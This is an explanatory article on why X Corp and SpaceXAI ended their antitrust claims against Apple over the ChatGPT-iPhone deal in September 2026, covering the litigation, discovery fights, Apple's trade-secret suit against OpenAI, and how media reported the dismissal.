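# Why X Corp and xAI ended their antitrust claims against Apple in September 2026: what was reported and what was guessed

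## The lawsuit against Apple and OpenAI, August to November 2025

On 14 September 2026 two of Elon Musk's companies, X Corp and SpaceXAI, told a federal court in Texas that they had "resolved" their antitrust claims against Apple. They kept suing Apple's co-defendant, OpenAI. They did not say in the filing whether they had settled with Apple, and their reason for ending the claims is still not public.

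The case is *X Corp. et al. v. Apple Inc. et al.*, before Judge Mark Pittman in Fort Worth. It concerns Apple's decision to build OpenAI's ChatGPT into the iPhone's software. Musk's companies called this an illegal pact between two monopolists. Apple and OpenAI answered that Apple had simply picked a first partner.

### The companies and the ChatGPT arrangement

X Corp runs the social network X, formerly Twitter. xAI develops the chatbot Grok, launched in November 2023. xAI acquired X for $33 billion in March 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now*. The two plaintiffs therefore already belonged to one group when they sued. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026, and reports from September 2026 use the name SpaceXAI.

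Apple makes the iPhone and controls the App Store, where iPhone users get their apps. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. By August 2025 about 700 million people used it every week, according to X Corp. and xAI's *Complaint* (2025), which opened the case. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 with Sam Altman, now its chief executive. When Musk brought the Texas case, he was already suing OpenAI in California, accusing it of betraying its founding mission, and OpenAI had countersued, accusing him of harassment.

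Apple and OpenAI announced their arrangement in June 2024, when Apple was introducing Apple Intelligence, its own set of AI features. Apple added ChatGPT to the operating systems of its phones, tablets and computers. *Elon Musk sues Apple and OpenAI, alleging they are stifling AI competition* (Liedtke, 2025) described ChatGPT as an "answer engine" for requests that Apple's built-in technology could not satisfy. ChatGPT can answer questions that Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant, cannot answer well. Users can also point the camera at an object and ask ChatGPT about it, or have ChatGPT draft an email in Apple's Writing Tools. In August 2025 no other chatbot was built into the iPhone in this way, though users could open any of them in a browser or download its app.

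OpenAI normally charges companies that build ChatGPT into their products. X Corp. and xAI alleged that it gave Apple the service for free because access to hundreds of millions of devices was worth more than a fee. They were less clear about what Apple would get. In one paragraph of the complaint, they said Apple and OpenAI "have already agreed on a way to share" the profits, but two paragraphs later they said Apple aims to reach a revenue-sharing agreement.

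### From a post on X to a complaint in court

The dispute began in August 2025, when xAI had just released new features for Grok and Musk was frustrated that the app had not climbed further in the App Store's charts. He wrote on X that Apple made it impossible for any AI company except OpenAI to reach first place, which he called "an unequivocal antitrust violation", as quoted in Lovejoy's *Apple asks judge to dismiss absurd AI claim by Elon Musk*. Altman accused Musk in reply of having manipulated X's algorithm to hurt competitors. Apple answered that the App Store is "designed to be fair and free of bias" and that its experts choose featured apps by objective criteria.

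Musk's post was factually wrong. Liedtke pointed out that the AI apps DeepSeek and Perplexity had both reached the top of the App Store's AI rankings, at least in some countries, after Apple announced its deal with OpenAI. Google's Gemini app later pushed ChatGPT out of first place too, according to heise's *Competition at the top of the charts*.

X Corp and xAI sued anyway on 25 August 2025, about two weeks after the post. Their 61-page complaint went far beyond the charts. They asked for damages, including trebled damages, and a permanent injunction, a court order forbidding the conduct for good. Their lawyers put the demand at more than $1 billion on the cover sheet. OpenAI called the suit part of Musk's "ongoing pattern of harassment".

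### The theory, and the answers to it

The plaintiffs argue that Apple builds only one chatbot into the iPhone, which gives that chatbot questions and requests from users ("prompts") that its rivals cannot get. They say the rivals therefore improve more slowly, and that as a result nobody builds the apps that might one day make an expensive iPhone unnecessary.

Apple and OpenAI each filed a motion to dismiss on 30 September 2025. In such a motion, a defendant asks the judge to end the case at the start, on the ground that the alleged facts, even if true, would not break the law.

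X Corp. and xAI's argument started from the claim that Apple's deal with OpenAI was exclusive. As evidence, they cited failed attempts by OpenAI's competitors to make deals with Apple. xAI had asked Apple to integrate Grok, without success. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had testified that Google could not reach an agreement with Apple because Apple had decided on ChatGPT. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, had competed for the deal and lost. The plaintiffs knew of no technical obstacle to offering several chatbots, and they noted that the phone maker Motorola had made deals with more than one chatbot company. They also argued that by shutting out the others, Apple gave up revenue it could have earned from them, which made sense only if it expected a share of OpenAI's future monopoly profits.

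In its motion to dismiss, Apple said that its agreement with OpenAI was "expressly not exclusive" and that everyone knew it intended to add other chatbots. MLex's *Apple moves to dismiss X Corp.'s US antitrust claims over OpenAI agreement* (2025) summarised the motion. MacRumors' *Apple Files Motion to Dismiss xAI Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Deal* linked Apple's plan to add other chatbots to reports that it was working to bring Gemini into Siri, which Pichai had also discussed publicly. Apple's lawyers also argued that antitrust law does not require a company to take on every chatbot at once, "regardless of quality, privacy or safety considerations", and that "choosing one partner first is not unlawful". OpenAI argued that the plaintiffs' own complaint contradicted their claim of exclusivity.

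Part of this disagreement is about facts, and the text of the contract would resolve it. The rest is about whether a deal is legally exclusive if Apple made no promise to keep others out, but in practice let in only ChatGPT and turned the others away. Apple's position was that it is not. In a brief of 4 November, which MLex (2025) summarised, its lawyers wrote that the plaintiffs had named no court that had ever accepted their theory, and that every case they cited involved agreements demanding exclusivity "expressly or in practice". The words "in practice" give the plaintiffs some room to argue that Apple's practice is what they were complaining about.

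A chatbot's developer can use prompts to improve the model, a better model draws more users, and more users send more prompts. X Corp. and xAI quoted testimony from Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, that heavier use helps the company improve the product. They put ChatGPT's share of the chatbot market at 80 percent or more and Grok's at no more than a few percent, and argued that the iPhone deal would lock in that gap.

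The plaintiffs wrote that Siri handled 1.5 billion requests a day worldwide in 2024, so the arrangement gave OpenAI exclusive access to as much as 55 percent of all potential chatbot prompts. This counts every request to Siri, including the alarms and weather reports that Siri can handle by itself. Only some requests reach ChatGPT, and the plaintiffs didn't say how many, so 55 percent is an upper limit and the real share could be far lower.

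The plaintiffs claimed billions of dollars in lost sales and company value, arguing that fewer prompts for Grok meant slower improvement, fewer customers and less investment. X Corp said it was harmed too, because Grok is a feature of the X app. OpenAI replied that this harm was speculative. According to MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss X Corp.'s US antitrust claims over Apple agreement* (2025), its lawyers argued that iPhone users can freely reach all of ChatGPT's competitors and that the integration covers only certain features on certain iPhones. The plaintiffs had conceded in their complaint that rival apps and websites work on the iPhone, but they argued that a separate app cannot answer through Siri and that many people who already have ChatGPT built in will never look for another chatbot.

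X Corp. and xAI argued that Apple, like OpenAI, gained from depriving Grok of prompts, because this delayed a "super app" that threatened Apple. Super apps combine messaging, payments, shopping and other services in a single app that works the same on any device, and Musk has long wanted to make X into one. A person who does everything inside a super app has less reason to pay up to $1,599 for an iPhone, since a cheap phone would run the same app. The plaintiffs, who put Apple's share of the US smartphone market at 65 percent, said Apple understood the danger. Eddy Cue, its head of services, had testified that people "may not need an iPhone 10 years from now". In an earlier antitrust case, the US Department of Justice had quoted an Apple manager who feared that super apps would "let the barbarians in at the gate".

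Dawn's *Apple, OpenAI ask US judge to dismiss Musk's suit over AI competition* (2025) reported that Apple told the court the plaintiffs did not "plausibly allege" any harm to competition. Apple also called the claims "speculation on top of speculation". That criticism is strongest against the plaintiffs' account of how Apple would benefit, which required Grok to become much better with Siri's prompts, X to become a successful super app in a country with no notable ones, and buyers to then leave the iPhone for cheaper phones. Liedtke pointed out that OpenAI had recruited Jony Ive, a former Apple designer, to build an AI device that many analysts thought could challenge the iPhone. The plaintiffs did not mention this device, and strengthening OpenAI would have been an odd way for Apple to protect the iPhone from AI.

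In a somewhat separate set of allegations, X Corp. and xAI accused Apple of pushing their apps down in the App Store to favour OpenAI. Their main evidence was how the store looked on 24 August 2025, the day before they sued. X was then the top free news app and Grok the second free productivity app, but neither appeared in "Must-Have Apps", the first list on the store's Apps page and one that Apple's editors control more than the others. ChatGPT was the only chatbot on the list. The list also included Dropbox, although it ranked 24th among free productivity apps, and the dating app Tinder, which ranked ninth in its own category. The plaintiffs also alleged that Apple had delayed updates to Grok and rejected numerous requests to feature it.

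This accusation differs from the one in Musk's post. Musk had said that rivals could not reach the top of the charts, whereas his lawyers cited X's and Grok's high chart rankings as evidence that Apple's editors were ignoring popular apps. Apple also told the court that X and Grok rank high in the App Store. The exhibit shows that Apple's editors left Grok out on one day, but not why, and editors who pick apps by judgement will always pass over some popular ones. The allegation about slow reviews is easier to test because Apple would have records of them.

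### Which claims were against whom

The plaintiffs brought ten claims, most of them under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. Section 1 of the act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and section 2 forbids monopolising a market, or trying or conspiring to do so.

| No. | Claim | Law | Defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlawful agreement | Sherman Act, section 1 | Apple and OpenAI |
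| 2 | Monopolising smartphones | Sherman Act, section 2 | Apple |
| 3 | Attempting to monopolise smartphones | Sherman Act, section 2 | Apple |
| 4 | Monopolising generative AI chatbots | Sherman Act, section 2 | OpenAI |
| 5 | Attempting to monopolise generative AI chatbots | Sherman Act, section 2 | OpenAI |
| 6 | Conspiring to monopolise both markets | Sherman Act, section 2 | Apple and OpenAI |
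| 7 | Civil conspiracy | State law | Apple and OpenAI |
| 8 | Unfair competition | State law | Apple and OpenAI |
| 9 | Agreement in restraint of trade | Texas antitrust act | Apple and OpenAI |
| 10 | Monopolising, or attempting or conspiring to | Texas antitrust act | Apple and OpenAI |

Each company therefore faced eight claims. Removing Apple from a case in this form would end claims 2 and 3 and leave the other eight against OpenAI alone. Apple's conduct would still be in dispute, because the plaintiffs would have to prove what Apple agreed to in order to prove an unlawful agreement or a conspiracy, and their monopoly claims against OpenAI also rely on the iPhone deal.

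### The order of 13 November 2025

X Corp and xAI first urged the court not to transfer the case out of Fort Worth, and on 16 October the judge kept it in Texas. He also told all the companies that they should move their headquarters to Fort Worth if they liked litigating there so much, according to Law360's *X. Corp et al v. Apple Inc. et al*.

Pittman denied both motions to dismiss on 13 November, in an order of a few sentences that 9to5Mac's *Apple and OpenAI fail to dismiss Elon Musk's antitrust lawsuit* printed. He wrote that the issues were better suited to summary judgment, a later stage at which a judge can decide a case without a trial if the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts. He added that nobody should read the order as "a judgment (or pre-judgment) on the merits". He did not explain why the motions failed, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI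 Suit Over Competition* (2025) noted, and he told the parties to file further arguments. The case could continue, but the order did not settle whether a phone maker that in practice allows only one chatbot has made an exclusive deal.

The ruling meant that Apple and OpenAI could not avoid discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents and testimony. Discovery is expensive and can expose contracts and internal emails that a company would rather keep private.

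A case that gets this far can still end without a verdict. The parties can reach a settlement, which is a contract that ends their dispute. One side may pay the other, they may exchange other promises, or they may simply agree to stop, and they often keep the terms confidential. A plaintiff can also ask for a voluntary dismissal, which ends a claim without any ruling on who was right. The plaintiff can bring the same claim again if the dismissal is "without prejudice", but not if it is "with prejudice". Settlements commonly lead to voluntary dismissals, but a plaintiff may also drop a claim without an agreement, for instance because the claim now looks weak or too costly. A plaintiff with two defendants may drop its claims against one and continue against the other.

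## The court fight and the companies' relations before the settlement, December 2025 to early September 2026

After Pittman let the case go ahead, the four companies spent much of the next eight months arguing over which documents each had to hand over. During those months, Apple made a deal with Google for a new Siri, Musk lost a separate case against OpenAI, and Apple sued OpenAI. People who later tried to explain the settlement pointed to several of these events, but no single event shows why X Corp and SpaceXAI dropped their claims against Apple.

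### Source code and disappearing messages

In December 2025 the companies agreed to take any dispute over X Corp's use of documents from the Texas case in a separate California suit against OpenAI to a Texas judge, Law360 reported on 22 December.

They agreed on little else. Pittman referred their discovery disputes to Hal R. Ray Jr., a magistrate judge, who handles such matters on a trial judge's behalf. For each request, Ray had to decide whether the documents were relevant to a claim or defence and worth the burden of producing. By late January, when the case was less than five months old, its docket had more than 135 entries and was, Ray wrote, "replete with countless discovery disputes".

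On 5 January 2026 X Corp and xAI asked the court to make OpenAI hand over its source code. They said they needed it in case the defendants argued that building Grok, or several chatbots at once, into the iPhone was not technically feasible. OpenAI replied that it had already produced a precise technical description of the relevant interfaces, the parts of its software through which other programs connect to it. As a compromise, it offered either to agree with the plaintiffs that neither side would use source code as evidence, or to give up any feasibility argument that depended on the code. The plaintiffs accepted neither offer.

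On 22 January, Ray refused the request for the source code (US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, *Order*, 2026). He found the code irrelevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok. Even if it were relevant, he wrote, the plaintiffs should first have tried to get the information from less sensitive material. The refusal probably did little damage to their case, because OpenAI had offered to drop the argument they wanted the code to rebut.

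At the same hearing, the plaintiffs asked for a search of former OpenAI researcher Jan Leike's files, and Ray told OpenAI to answer in writing by 29 January. Law360 reported on 30 January that OpenAI was opposing X Corp's attempt to question a former executive under oath before trial. OpenAI said he had nothing to do with the Apple deal.

In a brief of 2 February, OpenAI (2026) accused xAI of "systematic and intentional destruction" of relevant documents. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that xAI's staff did business on Signal and X's own XChat, messaging apps that can delete messages automatically. They also complained that the plaintiffs had so far produced a handful of corporate policies and no internal emails or messages.

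Their main evidence was a sworn statement from xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked there from April to July 2025. He described disappearing messages as "the default way to communicate within the company". He said he had discussed business with Musk only on Signal and XChat, and that Musk set those messages to disappear within a week. Executives set more sensitive messages to disappear sooner, he said. He didn't recall anyone telling him to keep documents for the lawsuit against OpenAI that was already under way.

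In November 2025 OpenAI had also asked the plaintiffs to admit that their executives and employees had used disappearing-message apps for messages relevant to the case since 10 June 2024, the day Apple and OpenAI announced their arrangement. The plaintiffs first objected that this was irrelevant. On 31 December they denied it, saying they were not currently aware of any such messages. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that counsel had of course not seen any, because the messages had disappeared.

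OpenAI asked the court for several remedies:

- to treat the plaintiffs' evasive answers as admissions;
- to order the plaintiffs and their executives to stop using disappearing messages for business, and to certify that they had stopped;
- to allow quick discovery into how much they had deleted, with a neutral forensic inspector and a special master, an outsider whom the court appoints to resolve disputes about the inspection;
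- to consider heavier penalties afterwards.

The lawyers noted that courts in similar cases had told juries to assume the missing evidence was unfavourable, and had sometimes ended the lawsuit.

The former finance chief knew xAI's habits at first hand, but he had since joined OpenAI. A company must keep relevant documents once it should expect litigation, and he left xAI a month before it sued, so it is arguable whether xAI already had that duty during the period he describes. OpenAI dated the duty to 10 June 2024, when Musk threatened to ban Apple devices at his companies if Apple built OpenAI's technology into its operating system. That date looks early, because Musk did not threaten to sue. OpenAI had a stronger argument for the weeks just before the complaint, when the plaintiffs must have been preparing it. It also cited a Delaware judge's 2022 conclusion, in Twitter's lawsuit against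 Musk, that people on Musk's side had probably let relevant Signal messages auto-delete.

In May the plaintiffs told Ray that they were still producing XChat and text messages. He gave them until 3 June to finish, and the court did not end the case over the messages.

### Cook's files and Musk's emails

The companies filed a new round of motions in April. On 3 April OpenAI asked for a search of Musk's email and chat accounts, including those at Tesla and SpaceX. X Corp and xAI filed a motion against OpenAI on 9 April, complaining that it had "persistently evaded" their requests although depositions were due to begin that month. They filed another against Apple on 15 April. On 27 April Apple asked the court to stop X Corp from deposing its chief executive, Tim Cook, and another senior executive, according to *Apple Fights X's Bid To Depose Cook Over OpenAI Deal* (Jarvis, 2026).

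The plaintiffs and OpenAI resolved the 9 April motion between themselves. Ray heard the rest of the April motions on 13 May and ruled on them the same day in the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026).

| Who asked | Request | Ray's answer on 13 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Musk's Tesla and SpaceX emails, and his other chat accounts | Yes, where relevant to the case, by 3 June |
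| X Corp and xAI | A search of Tim Cook's files | No |
| X Corp and xAI | A search of the files of Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software | Yes, by 17 June |
| X Corp and xAI | Documents about Apple's agreement with Google | Only those on possible exclusivity, by 17 June |
| X Corp and xAI | A search of another Apple employee's files on smartphone competition | No |
| X Corp and xAI | Apple's weekly integration reports for a longer period | Yes, up to 31 July |
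| X Corp and xAI | Documents about Apple's rules for its own staff's use of AI | Only the rules themselves |

The plaintiffs argued that Cook and Federighi had both made strategic decisions about the OpenAI deal. Ray accepted that Federighi had probably been a key decision-maker and might hold evidence that Apple had not yet produced. But he found that the plaintiffs had not explained what Cook's files would add to Federighi's. The order covered only Cook's files and did not decide Apple's separate attempt to prevent Cook's deposition.

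Ray's refusal to allow discovery on smartphone competition may have mattered more to Apple. Two of the ten claims accused Apple alone of monopolising smartphones or trying to, and the plaintiffs wanted material on its iPhone plans, sales and market share. Ray said the case was about building OpenAI's software into Apple Intelligence, and that general competition among phone makers went far beyond it. The two claims survived, but the plaintiffs had less material to prove them with.

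The parties also fought over Musk's emails. The plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court that they did not represent Tesla or SpaceX and that the accounts were outside their clients' control. OpenAI answered that Musk ran all these companies and used the accounts for all of them. Ray agreed that Musk controlled the accounts, as a California court had found in July 2025 in Musk's other suit against OpenAI.

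X Corp and xAI objected to the order and asked Pittman to pause it while he considered the objection. He rejected both a day later, in June, according to 9to5Mac's *Court orders Elon Musk to turn over Tesla and SpaceX emails*. Pittman noted that xAI's chief financial officer had sent financial updates about xAI to Musk's SpaceX email address, and wrote, "That alone is sufficient to compel discovery here". He set no new deadline for handing over the emails.

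### The timetable

In October 2025, Pittman put the case on a four-week trial docket beginning on 19 October 2026 and told the parties to finish discovery by 22 May, according to MLex's *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements set for Oct 2026* (2025). An amended schedule, already in force when Ray ruled in May, extended the discovery deadline by ten weeks, to 31 July.

Under the amended schedule, discovery had ended about six weeks before X Corp and SpaceXAI announced on 14 September that they had resolved their claims against Apple. The next step would normally have been summary judgment, as Pittman had indicated in November. The trial had been set for 19 October, but judges often move later dates when they extend discovery, so that date may have changed by early September. If it had not, the plaintiffs ended their claims against Apple five weeks before a trial could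 begin.

### Gemini, Grok and Siri

Apple had said in 2025 that it intended to add other chatbots. By May 2026 it had an agreement with Google. According to 9to5Mac, Google's Gemini would power the new Siri under that agreement. Unlike ChatGPT, Gemini was to supply technology for Siri itself. The agreement gave Apple a second major AI partner but did not by itself open Siri to all chatbots.

OpenAI used the Google agreement in its defence. If Apple could turn to OpenAI's competitor for Siri, its deal with OpenAI looked less exclusive. The plaintiffs responded by asking how the agreement had come about, what the two companies had negotiated and whether others had competed for it. Ray thought this too broad, but he ordered Apple to produce documents that referred to possible exclusivity clauses for the AI provider in its products. Such a clause could have helped the plaintiffs argue that Apple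 was still shutting out Grok, now in favour of Google. If there was no such clause, that would have supported Apple's account that it had merely picked a first partner.

These court orders show no sign of a similar agreement for Grok. In May, Ray still summarised the plaintiffs' grievance as Grok's exclusion from the iPhone's operating system, and in June 9to5Mac mentioned only the Gemini deal. Apple and Musk's companies may have been discussing Grok privately, or Apple may have changed its position over the summer.

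Apple was not yet subject to European rules for voice assistants either. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on very large technology platforms, can cover virtual assistants, but the EU had not designated any by 14 September, according to *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* (Constantin, 2026).

### Musk's position and his other cases against OpenAI

SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, in the middle of discovery. By the May hearing, where the lawyers disputed access to Musk's SpaceX email account, SpaceX had owned xAI for three months. Ray based his ruling on Musk's control of the account, however, and not on the takeover.

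Musk and xAI also lost two cases against OpenAI in California that spring. In May 2026 a jury decided against Musk in the older suit over OpenAI's founding mission. On 15 June a judge dismissed a suit xAI had brought in September 2025, accusing OpenAI of taking its trade secrets through former xAI employees. The judge found that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information, and did not let xAI amend its complaint again, according to Law360's *X.AI Corp. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* (2025).

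Neither case was about the iPhone deal, and Apple was not a defendant in either, so the outcomes decided none of the ten claims in Texas. But they left Musk's companies with fewer live claims against OpenAI by the time the companies ended their claims against Apple.

### Apple's trade-secret suit against OpenAI

On 10 July 2026, while Apple and OpenAI were still co-defendants in Texas, Apple sued OpenAI in a federal court in California. Fortune (2026) called this "an extraordinary move". Apple said OpenAI was using stolen secrets to develop consumer devices, the business for which OpenAI had recruited Jony Ive.

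Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) named OpenAI, two former Apple employees and io Products, a hardware company that OpenAI had agreed in 2025 to buy for about $6.5 billion. Apple sued under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law that protects confidential business information, and accused the two former employees of breaking their confidentiality agreements.

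One of them, the engineer Chang Liu, left Apple for OpenAI on 22 January 2026. Apple alleged that he kept a work laptop and found in February that a software bug still let him into Apple's network storage. It said he downloaded dozens of confidential files over several weeks while developing hardware for OpenAI. Apple also alleged that he coached Alyssa Peng, a colleague who was still at Apple, on how to copy files and "avoid trouble with the security team". Peng joined OpenAI in April.

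The other, Tang Yew Tan, had spent 24 years at Apple and led product design for the iPhone and the Apple Watch before becoming OpenAI's chief hardware officer. According to Apple, he told job candidates who still worked at Apple to bring "Actual parts" to their interviews for "show and tell". Apple also claimed that OpenAI had misled one of its suppliers into using a secret metal-finishing technique by letting the supplier believe that Apple had agreed. More than 400 former Apple employees worked at OpenAI by then, though Apple conceded that hiring them was not itself the problem.

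Apple and OpenAI were still partners in the ChatGPT project after the suit, as JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) pointed out. Apple stated in a footnote that their ChatGPT agreement "is not at issue here" and had no connection with the alleged theft. But the two companies now had reason to distrust each other while they were defending the same deal against the same plaintiffs.

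In a public reply, OpenAI wrote that "we do not have, nor want, any of their trade secrets" and that it wished Apple had raised the issues before going to court. Apple had told the court that it wrote to OpenAI in February and never got an answer. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI may have meant the specific accusations that came later. Apple's investigation was at an early stage in February, and Apple described its letter as raising a general concern about confidential information.

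Apple asked for a preliminary injunction on 3 August, according to Daily Journal's *Apple seeks injunction in trade secrets suit against OpenAI* (2026). This pretrial order would have barred OpenAI from using or soliciting Apple's confidential information. The judge, Edward Davila, had not ruled when X Corp and SpaceXAI dropped their claims against Apple in Texas. Musk's companies and Apple could therefore have known about the accusations and the injunction request when they settled, but not about the later events described below.

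On 13 October Davila granted part of Apple's request for faster discovery. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) described the ruling. The defendants had to hand over the forensic copies they had already made of devices, guides for interviewing Apple candidates, and Liu's conversations with Peng on the messaging app LINE since 1 January. They had 14 days, or five for material already collected. Apple could also depose Liu, Tan and Peng and question the companies.

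Davila gave Apple only part of what it asked for. He refused early access to all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries for consumer devices, and put off requests for "Apple Originated Information" until Apple defined the term more precisely. OpenAI and the other defendants had complained that Apple wanted to rummage through a competitor's files, which Davila called "not entirely frivolous". But he found Apple's concern that logs and other traces on the devices would disappear "well-taken", as Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* also reported. He did not decide whether anyone had stolen anything.

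The next day's agenda included Apple's injunction request and OpenAI's motion to dismiss the suit, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Apple, OpenAI Head to Court in High-Stakes AI Trade Secret Fight* (2026). OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to collect forensic images of 14 employees' devices, as reported by Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. OpenAI gave up little by promising not to use the secrets if, as it maintained, it had none of Apple's to use.

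On 14 October, OpenAI in turn told the court that a former employee had taken confidential files about an unreleased product and given the information to Apple. It asked for time to investigate and perhaps bring counterclaims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. Bot Mutiny reported that the employee had allegedly sent more than a hundred files to personal accounts before returning to Apple. Apple replied that it could not find any confidential OpenAI information, and complained that OpenAI had not warned it before going to the court.

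Later in October, Davila ordered OpenAI to give Apple more information about its recruitment and its employees' use of devices and tools (AppleInsider, *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information*, 2026). He scheduled the trial for July 2027 (AppleInsider, *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027*, 2026).

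## The filing of 14 September 2026 and the first reports

X Corp and SpaceXAI asked Judge Pittman on Monday 14 September to dismiss their claims against Apple, and he dismissed them the same day. Their lawyers wrote in the filing: "Plaintiffs have resolved their claims in this Action against Defendant Apple Inc." They did not say how the companies had resolved the claims, or why. Reporters had little more than that sentence for most of the day, and some claimed more than it could support.

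### The request and the order

Katz (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* that X Corp and SpaceXAI asked for a dismissal with prejudice and that Apple did not oppose the request. Such a dismissal prevents the companies from bringing the same claims against Apple again. Pittman granted the request and left the claims against OpenAI in place.

Katz did not name the procedural rule, but these steps fit Rule 41(a)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A plaintiff in federal court can drop a case by giving notice only until the defendant answers the complaint or asks for summary judgment. Apple would have had to answer soon after Pittman refused to dismiss the case in November 2025. After that, the plaintiffs needed either an agreement signed by every party that had appeared in the case or an order from the judge. Those parties included OpenAI, which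 X Corp and SpaceXAI were still suing, and going to the judge meant they did not need its signature.

Under Rule 41(a)(2), a dismissal is without prejudice unless the judge's order states otherwise. X Corp and SpaceXAI therefore gave up more than the rule required. A year earlier their lawyers had put the demand at more than $1 billion, and plaintiffs rarely abandon a claim of that size for good without getting something in return. A defendant who settles normally insists on dismissal with prejudice, since the plaintiff could otherwise take the deal and sue again. X Corp settled a trademark suit brought against it by the marketing firm X Social Media, and that case ended with prejudice in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s X Corp. Settles Legal Marketing Firm’s Trademark Suit*.

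The request for a dismissal with prejudice therefore suggested a settlement with Apple but did not prove one. Plaintiffs who no longer expect to win also sometimes give up a claim permanently, for instance so that the defendant will not oppose the dismissal or ask the judge to make them pay its costs.

The order ended the two smartphone claims, which were against Apple alone, and left OpenAI facing the other eight.

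Constantin said that day that a voluntary dismissal "is not a finding". The order does not give OpenAI a ruling that the iPhone deal was lawful, or give X Corp and SpaceXAI an admission by Apple.

The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar situation in *Lawlor v. National Screen Service* (1955). A business that rented out film posters had sued a competitor and several film studios over exclusive licences. The parties settled, and a court dismissed the case with prejudice in 1943, but the business sued again six years later. The Supreme Court held that the earlier dismissal left open whether the licences were legal, because no judge had made findings about them, and that it did not bar a suit over what the defendants did after it. X Corp and SpaceXAI might likewise be able to sue Apple if it shuts out Grok in some new way, unless they have promised not to.

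### What "resolved" can mean

Lawyers often use "resolved" to tell a court that a dispute is over without describing how it ended. Here it could mean that Apple made a payment or promised to treat Grok or the X app differently. It could equally mean that the parties agreed to end the claims without any payment or promise, which would have spared Apple a trial and let the plaintiffs concentrate on OpenAI.

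On 14 September it was also possible that the plaintiffs had dropped their claims without a deal with Apple. "Resolved" would have been an odd word for that, but only the plaintiffs' lawyers had used it, and they had not said that Apple agreed to anything.

The parties had no general duty to say more. Businesses that settle their own dispute usually just tell the court that it is over. A judge has to approve a settlement only in cases such as class actions, where it binds people who took no part in the negotiations. The lack of terms or reasons was therefore normal and is weak evidence of anything unusual in the deal.

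Reporters often treat "resolved" as another word for "settled". MyNewsLA did so in an unrelated case, in which two people from southern California had sued Apple over its alleged claims that its watches were water-resistant. Their lawyers told the judge that the two had resolved their individual claims, and MyNewsLA reported that they had settled. This reading is usually right, but it is an inference when the lawyers have said nothing else.

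### Reuters and Bloomberg

Mike Scarcella of Reuters wrote in his first report, published in Claims Journal as *Musk’s X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026), that X Corp and SpaceXAI had given the court no reason for their request and had not said whether they had settled. He added that the companies would continue to pursue their claims against OpenAI.

Musk's companies, Apple and OpenAI did not immediately respond to his requests for comment. Their silence probably means little, because they had not had long to reply. Other outlets were already reusing his text before 10 a.m. Fort Worth time.

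Scarcella wrote in his opening sentence that the two companies had "resolved their lawsuit", although half of it was still going. The rest of his report was more exact. Reuters corrected the error in a longer version, which ran in Deccan Chronicle as *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026), writing that the companies had "resolved their claims against Apple" in a lawsuit that also involved OpenAI. Reuters still reported no reason and nothing about a settlement, but now described the outcome as the end of a "high-profile legal battle" between Musk and Apple over control of the chatbot market.

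Bloomberg reported the same day that the companies had asked the judge to dismiss the claims, and also used the word "resolves". Constantin, who relied on Bloomberg's report, stressed that the claims against OpenAI still stood and that the filing contained no terms. She also wrote that "Nobody has said what was agreed", which assumes that the two sides had agreed on something. The assumption was reasonable, but neither side had confirmed it.

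### How other outlets worded it

Two technology sites reported only what the companies had done in court, without implying a deal (Bonk, 2026, *Elon Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI just moved to dismiss their lawsuit*; AppleInsider, 2026, *Elon Musk's X corp files to dismiss App Store favoritism case*). AppleInsider's headline gives a lopsided idea of the case, however, because App Store favouritism was only the plaintiffs' secondary complaint.

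Others used words that suggest a retreat. MacRumors' headline, *Musk Drops Apple Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Siri Deal, Keeps Suing OpenAI* (2026), is accurate about both defendants, and the site noted that the companies had not explained their request or mentioned a settlement. But a reader could take "drops" to mean that Musk got nothing, and could read "withdraws" the same way in *Musk withdraws lawsuit against Apple over OpenAI deal* (Kitson, 2026). "Walk Away" suggests this more strongly in *Musk's X Corp and xAI Walk Away From Massive Apple Lawsuit* (Qureshi, 2026), published by the news site iPhone in Canada.

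At the other extreme, The News International's *Elon Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI settle federal antitrust lawsuit against Apple* (2026) reported a settlement outright. The Chinese headline of 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下X和SpaceXAI动议撤回针对苹果和OpenAI的诉讼* (2026) means that Musk's companies had moved to withdraw their suit against both Apple and OpenAI.

Five claims in these reports went beyond the evidence or against it:

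| Claim | Who made it | Evidence on 14 September | What is known now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's companies and Apple had settled | The News International; Kitson, a day later | Suggestive, but neither side had confirmed it | Right |
| The deal had financial terms | The News International | None | Not public |
| Apple got a "free pass" | Qureshi | None | Not public |
| The whole case was over | The News International | The plaintiffs had said they would keep suing OpenAI | Wrong |
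| The companies were dropping their claims against OpenAI too | 凤凰网 | The plaintiffs had said the opposite | Wrong |

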